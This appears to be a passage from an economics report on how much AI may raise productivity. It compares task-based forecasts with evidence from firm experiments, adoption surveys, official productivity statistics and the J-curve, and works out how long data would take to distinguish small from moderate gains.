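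History therefore shows that task lists can miss the largest gains from a technology, but also that those gains can arrive after a ten-year forecast ends. AI may deliver them sooner than electric motors did, because an office can often change its workflow without a new building. But AT&T's problem was coordination, which is also a problem for software firms and hospitals.

### New tasks

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish two effects of automation on workers: displacement, in which machines take over some tasks, and reinstatement, in which innovation creates new tasks where people have an advantage. Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that an exposure list shows where displacement might happen but leaves out reinstatement.

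Supervising AI agents is one task that has clearly grown. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, found that more than 10 percent of users managed at least three agents at once at some point each week. About 27 percent used "skills", reusable instructions for complex workflows. The heaviest users within OpenAI spent their time delegating, monitoring and reviewing several streams of work.

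The value of these new tasks is much harder to estimate. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much text with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025, but this does not show that the legal department became 13 times as productive. Supervision is also partly extra work created by using AI, so more of it does not necessarily mean more output.

Automation can change the skills a job requires even if it creates no new tasks. Gans describes work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether a machine takes over the more expert or the less expert part of a job. An accounting clerk who no longer does routine bookkeeping may instead handle unusual cases and difficult clients. Fewer people can do that job, so wages may rise while employment falls. If software takes over the hardest part instead, more people qualify and wages may fall. Acemoglu's static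 estimate weighted occupations by their total wages, and those weights change when the jobs do.

### Firms that redesigned their work

Most experiments with AI do not change how work is organised. Johnston and colleagues summarise one by Dillon and co-authors, who gave workers an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The tool saved workers time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that it changed which tasks they did or how many.

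*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of redesign. All 515 fast-growing startups in the study received AI models, credits to use them and technical training. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, a randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their production, teams and business models around AI. The other startups attended general workshops on entrepreneurship.

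The startups that saw the case studies found 44 percent more uses for AI than those that did not, completed 12 percent more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside capital was 39.5 percent lower, and their demand for labour did not change. Both groups had the same tools, so the difference came from knowing where to use them.

This is strong evidence that access to AI is not enough, but the 1.9 figure should not go into a forecast for the whole economy. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, and young firms can double their revenue by winning a few customers. One startup in the programme went from no revenue to $40,000 with four paying customers. Startups also have few old routines to replace. The case studies may also have helped firms find more uses for AI without restructuring, and the experiment does not separate that effect from the effect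 of restructuring.

The effects of new technology and of reorganising work are easier to separate at a large Latin American bank, although the technology was a mobile app, not AI. *Reorganizing Work Inside the Firm* (Brandimarti, Minni and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) studies the bank after it introduced the app in 2018. The app automated routine transactions and raised output per worker by roughly 20 percent. The bank had hoped that staff would use the time they saved to arrange loans for small businesses, but they mostly handled more routine transactions. They moved to business lending only after January 2021, when the bank began to redefine their role and judge them on it. Employees who had been there longest changed most slowly.

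A static estimate could have captured the first gain at the bank, because the app sped up tasks already on the list, but it would have missed the later change in the mix of work. The draft mainly counts transactions, so it does not show how much that change was worth.

Evidence on team size also suggests that firms could organise work differently. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI performed as well as two-person teams without it on product development problems. *AI-Native Firms* found that US startups built around AI were 25 percent smaller than other startups of the same age and industry, with fewer managers and similar valuations. But founders who build companies around AI may differ from other founders in other ways, and valuations reflect investors' hopes as well as what firms produce.

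### What restructuring costs and how much it can add

Restructuring can also create work. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that AI has moved the bottleneck from producing work to verifying it. Suppose a firm's reviewer can check 10 reports a day and receives 8. If reports arrive at random and some take longer to check than others, a standard queueing formula puts the average time from arrival to approval at 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. If AI helps the writers produce 9.5 reports a day, output rises by 19 percent, but approval takes an average of two days. If they produce 12, the backlog grows indefinitely and output cannot exceed 10. The firm then needs more reviewers, quicker checks or fewer reports that need checking.

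Changing established processes can reduce productivity for a time. Using US Census data for 2017 and 2021, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that manufacturers who adopted industrial AI lost productivity and profit before they gained, and that the losses were concentrated in older businesses. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe a similar result for electronic medical records. Some hospitals cut costs after several years, but hospitals without many IT workers nearby had substantially higher costs six years after adoption.

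Theory also gives reason to expect little from small adjustments. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that when technology improves smoothly, redrawing the boundaries between jobs usually saves very little compared with the technology's direct effect. As in Hulten's theorem, small changes to an arrangement that was already the best make little difference. Larger reorganisations happen when the number of jobs changes or when standard interfaces make it easier to hand work over.

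This fits the insurance example, in which the single check saves almost nothing when reliability is just above 64 percent. The error from ignoring restructuring is therefore small at first and grows as AI improves. Self-improving AI would make it grow faster, if reliability improves in ordinary office work as well as in AI research.

However large the saving on a redesigned task, it raises aggregate productivity only in proportion to the task's share of spending. Suppose restructuring raised the labour saving in Acemoglu's estimate from 27 to 73 percent, as in the insurance example with perfect AI. His formula would then give a TFP gain of 1.8 percent over ten years instead of 0.66. (The exact formula with an elasticity of 0.5 gives 2.4 percent.)

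Restructuring could also make AI profitable for more tasks, as it does for the office at 70 percent reliability. If firms used AI on half of Acemoglu's exposed tasks instead of 23 percent, the gain would be 3.9 percent by his method. Using AI on all of them would raise the gain to 7.8 percent, or about 11 percent by the exact formula.

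## How fast firms adopt AI and what productivity statistics show

Gains that large would require firms to use AI on every task where it can help, and in 2026 most firms were far from doing so. A new AI capability takes time to raise measured productivity because a company has to turn it into a product, other firms have to start using the product regularly, and their use has to raise output in a way that statisticians can record.

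### Three delays

OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, but until late 2022 people mostly reached such models through computer programs or a website for developers. Then ChatGPT gave the public a chat window. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues treat the chat window as an innovation in its own right because it made the models far easier to use.

The second delay is usually longer. Baily and colleagues summarise case studies in which information, healthcare, finance and electricity companies were experimenting with AI, but regulation, skill shortages and high costs often held them back, and some projects disappointed. The third delay comes from the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up. Alex Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait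 for reviews and attend meetings.

Better AI could shorten some parts of each delay more than others.

| Delay | Better AI could shorten | Better AI may not shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to product | Cutting costs and errors, connecting AI to existing software | Safety approvals, building data centres |
| Product to regular use | Setting up the system, training staff, supervising output | Settling who is liable, earning trust, changing rules that require a person's signature |
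| Use to measured output | Redesigning workflows, checking results | Replacing buildings and equipment, moving workers to new jobs |

Adoption delays caused by cost are the easiest to shorten. Baily and colleagues estimate that the price of a given amount of computing on graphics chips fell by about 24 percent a year between 2007 and 2024. Agents could also remove much of the cost of fitting AI into a business. For example, a hospital could have an agent make appointments and file insurance claims in its existing software, rather than have programmers connect AI to its booking system.

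Improving a model's accuracy at reading scans does not settle who is liable when it misreads one. Trust depends partly on reliability, which people learn by watching a system over time. If a new model arrives every few months, a cautious firm may have to start testing again each time, so rapid progress could even slow adoption where mistakes are expensive.

### How many firms use AI

The main official source on AI use by US firms is a survey that the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 percent of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed, a trade news site, reports that a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, puts the share at just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

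These figures count each firm once, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also weights firms by employment, which raises the adoption rate from 18 to 32 percent. Surveys of individuals give still higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 41 percent of people used generative AI for work in November 2025.

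| Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI | Second quarter of 2026 | Just over 21% |
| US firms using AI, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| People using generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
| US workers who use AI at work every day (Gallup) | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 13% |
| Organisations using AI (McKinsey) | November 2025 | 88% |

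Baily and colleagues, who collected the last two figures, think McKinsey's is so high mainly because its sample contains many large corporations. But size can't be the whole explanation. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* breaks down the Census Bureau's figures for August 2026 by employer size, and even among the largest employers, only a little over a third reported using AI in the previous two weeks. The wording of the question and the choice of respondents must matter too.

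A change in the survey's wording also makes the trend hard to follow. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and since then it has asked about use in any business function (Federal Reserve 2026). Under the old question, Allen reports, the share of firms using AI grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. Under the new one, it rose from about 18 percent around the start of 2026 to just over 21 percent in the second quarter. At that pace, the odds that a firm uses AI would grow by a little under 50 percent a year, compared with 67 percent in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario.

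That comparison is rough because their scenario counts pieces of work, while the Census Bureau counts firms. The Bureau counts a firm as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot for help with an email or the whole company has reorganised around agents. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most US firms were not using AI very intensively, or at all.

### What executives report and expect

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-nine percent of firms used AI, but 89 percent of executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent said it had not affected employment. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

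The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years and to reduce employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25 percent, or about 0.75 percentage points a year. The survey measures productivity as sales per employee, so the fair comparison is with forecasts of labour productivity. Acemoglu's estimate comes to about 0.1 points a year and Aghion and Bunel's to about 1, which is much closer to what the American executives expected.

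Businesses have become better at predicting whether they will use AI. In the BEA paper that TechInformed describes, firms in late 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent within six months, but it grew by only 14 percent. By the end of 2025, their forecast was almost exactly right. Nobody has yet been able to check their productivity forecasts, which are much harder to make. Sales per employee can also rise because a firm takes customers from a competitor, which brings no gain to the economy as a whole.

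Executives may already be overestimating how much AI raises productivity. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that adoption was "widespread but shallow" and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. Bove (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, describes the same gap in an Atlanta Fed study of about 750 executives. The study attributed the gap to delays before extra output appears in revenue, but wishful thinking among executives could also explain it.

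Baslandze and colleagues also found that the gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. If that pattern holds, Acemoglu's formula will miss part of the effect even with accurate inputs, because it counts only cost savings on existing tasks.

### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They consider AI a transformative technology, so their case does not depend on its progress stalling. They contrast their view with what they call technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle between a capability and its benefits.

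Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example of a bottleneck, according to *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026). AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Suppose a drug needs four years in the laboratory and eight in trials. Even if AI made the laboratory work instant, the wait for patients would fall only from twelve years to eight. Shortening it further would require redesigning the trials. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to make such reforms, so they do not think the bottlenecks are permanent.

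People who expect faster adoption can reply that AI can now do most of the work of adopting a technology. Firms had to redesign their factories around electric motors themselves, but an AI agent can help with its own adoption. It can read a firm's manuals, move data between old programs, write the missing software, draft the compliance documents and answer employees' questions. It can also operate the same screens that employees use, so the firm doesn't have to replace its systems first. When the agent improves, every customer can have the better version the same day.

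Imas expects training, reorganisation and better tools to bring AI's productivity gains into the national statistics fairly soon, and points out that agents were already doing tasks that people had done by hand only weeks earlier. He also thinks double-digit growth is extremely unlikely, so expecting quick adoption does not require expecting explosive growth. Individuals have adopted AI quickly. By late 2024, nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, which *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) describes as faster adoption than that of personal computers or the internet at a comparable stage.

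The reply is convincing for delays that consist of work, such as connecting software or writing instructions, but much weaker for delays spent waiting for someone else's decision. An agent can prepare a planning application in an hour, but the authority may still take six months to approve it. Staff at the Latin American bank had the time and technology for business lending for years, but moved into it only after the bank changed how it evaluated their performance. AI will therefore probably spread through office work much faster than electricity spread through factories, but Kapoor and colleagues are likely to be right about hospitals, construction and government for some time.

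### Why labour productivity and TFP diverged

US labour productivity was 2.9 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), an investment firm's commentary. But growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the other main measure, was slowing. The St. Louis Fed's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) gives official yearly rates of 1.6 percent for 2023, 1.5 percent for 2024 and 0.8 percent for 2025.

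Capital deepening explains much of the difference. Sytsma found that extra capital per hour worked added about 0.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the 2010s and about 0.9 since 2023. Improvements in the workforce added 0.2 points in the earlier period and 0.4 in the later one. Together, these increases raise labour productivity growth by 0.8 points without any increase in TFP growth.

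Firms also worked their existing equipment and staff harder. If a delivery company puts more parcels in each van because business is good, output per hour rises even though technology hasn't improved. The San Francisco Fed publishes a TFP series that removes this effect, and GSFM cites it as evidence that underlying efficiency was slowing. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent rise in output per hour to investment and heavier use of equipment and labour.

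Labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) diverged similarly in the 1990s. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) shows labour productivity pulling ahead of TFP from about mid-1996, early in the computer boom. The paper uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of high productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the model gives 57 percent based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on TFP. With data only up to 1997, the signal was also unclear, even though we now know a boom was under way.

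This precedent is a reason not to dismiss AI just because TFP is weak. It gives little support for expecting a boom, since it is a single case and investment can also outpace any benefit.

Labour productivity has since strengthened. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020. Growth over the year to that quarter was 2.4 percent. Since the end of 2019, labour productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. The latest official TFP figure is still for 2025, and the Bureau's *Productivity* page now gives it as 0.9 percent.

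Annual labour productivity growth has been about 0.8 percentage points higher since 2019. That is not far below the 1 point that Aghion and Bunel's estimate implies for AI, but it can't all be due to AI, because Carollo and colleagues find that most of the increase predates generative AI. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, told 第一财经 in July 2026 that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. In the same report, the economist Ilian Mihov said he calculated that TFP in the same economy was falling in 2026.

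### The J-curve

Productivity may look weak because firms are investing in ways that statisticians don't count. If a company spends $100 million on a factory, the national accounts record an investment, but if it spends the money on redesigning its work and retraining its staff, they record much of it as an ordinary cost. As a result, measured productivity first falls below its true level and later rises above it, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

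Suppose the insurance office produces $100,000 worth of services a month, and its staff spend a tenth of their hours for a year redesigning how they handle claims. They process 6 percent fewer claims during that year, so monthly output falls to $94,000. Hours and equipment stay the same, so measured productivity also falls by 6 percent. Yet the staff have also produced something valuable, a better way of working. Once they return to their normal work, monthly output rises to, say, $106,000. Measured productivity is now 13 percent above its low point, and part of that rise is the return on the year of redesign.

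For the whole economy, the effect on measured TFP growth is roughly

$$g_{\text{measured}} \approx g_{\text{true}} - \Delta i + s_U\, g_U$$

where $i$ is uncounted investment as a share of output and $\Delta i$ its change over the year. The last term is the contribution of past uncounted investment, which is its share of income, $s_U$, times its growth rate, $g_U$. Early on, the second term dominates and measured growth is too low. Later, the third term dominates and measured growth is too high.

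Imas cites an estimate by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson that including the uncounted investment connected with software and computer hardware would put the level of TFP 15.9 percent above the official figure. Furman also sees firms on the falling part of the productivity J-curve. He divides them into those that have put many people to work on AI without results yet, the majority that barely use it, and perhaps 10 percent that have learned how to benefit. This agrees with McElheran and colleagues' finding that manufacturers lost productivity before they gained it.

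But the formula also limits how much missing growth the J-curve can explain. Uncounted investment lowers measured growth only when it rises, so a high but steady level is not enough. To hide Aghion and Bunel's gain of 0.68 points a year completely, uncounted investment would have to rise by at least 0.68 percent of GDP every year, reaching 3.4 percent after five years. Mismeasurement could plausibly hide a large gain for a year or two, but not for a decade. If TFP growth is still ordinary in the early 2030s, the more likely explanation will be that the gains have not arrived.

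### How long it takes to tell 0.07 from 0.68

Acemoglu estimates that AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, while Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.68. US TFP grew by an average of about 1.3 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. That was 0.4 points above its average since 1987, a difference close to halfway between the two estimates.

Revisions to productivity statistics can be large relative to the gap. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) for March first put labour productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 2.8 percent. Less than three weeks later, the figure was revised to 1.8 percent, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). That revision lowered growth over the year from 2.8 to 2.5 percent. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was revised up from 3.6 to 4.9 percent, which raised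 growth over the year from the 2.1 percent reported in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent. Each revision changed growth over the year by 0.3 percentage points, or half the gap. The revision to TFP growth for 2025, from 0.8 to 0.9 percent, was also larger than the effect Acemoglu expects AI to have in a year.

Ordinary fluctuations are a bigger problem than revisions. TFP grew by 3.9 percent in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic, and fell by 1.1 percent in 2022. Averaging over more years reduces this noise, but slowly. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ (a measure of how far a typical year is from the average), the average over $n$ years has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose we wait $n$ years and then pick whichever estimate is closer to the average. To be right 95 percent of the time,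 we need

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 1.645\,\sigma}{0.61}\right)^2$$

The formula uses 1.645 because a random error exceeds 1.645 times its typical size in a given direction 5 percent of the time. It assumes that one year's fluctuation doesn't help predict the next, and that we know how fast TFP would have grown without AI. In practice we have to estimate that growth rate from past data, and the last column of the table does this using the 38 yearly growth rates between 1987 and 2025.

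| Standard deviation of yearly growth | Years needed if growth without AI is known | Years needed if we estimate it from 1987–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 7 | 9 |
| 1 point | 29 | 124 |
| 1.8 points, as in 2021–2025 | 94 | No number is enough |

One point is a reasonable guess for a decade without a pandemic. On that assumption, someone who knew the trend without AI would still have about a one in six chance of picking the wrong estimate after ten years, when both forecasts end. A mistake is a little less likely than the table suggests, because a very good year often precedes a bad one, as in 2021 and 2022, and economists can remove some of the noise by adjusting for how hard firms use their equipment. But changes in the trend from one decade to the next make a mistake more likely. Either way, national TFP figures are unlikely to settle by 2034 whether Acemoglu's estimate or Aghion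 and Bunel's is closer.

If AI added three percentage points a year to TFP growth, two years of data would be enough to detect the effect, assuming annual growth has a standard deviation of one point. Productivity statistics are therefore already evidence against the prediction that AI would transform the economy by 2025, but they do little to distinguish a small gain from a moderate one.

Comparing industries may reveal AI's effects sooner than economy-wide statistics do. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that labour productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. This is consistent with AI raising productivity, because information companies use it most. But they may also have bought the most new equipment, so part of the rise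 could be capital deepening. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels's *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026) estimates its effects indirectly. The paper's main model links AI to higher productivity, but the results depend on how the model is set up.

Measuring the inputs to the forecasts would be quicker still. Acemoglu assumes that firms will profitably use AI on tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP within ten years, while Aghion and Bunel assume 30 percent. A survey that recorded which tasks firms use AI for, how often, and how much they save after checking the results could show which assumption is closer years before TFP data could. Official surveys still mostly record whether a firm uses AI at all.
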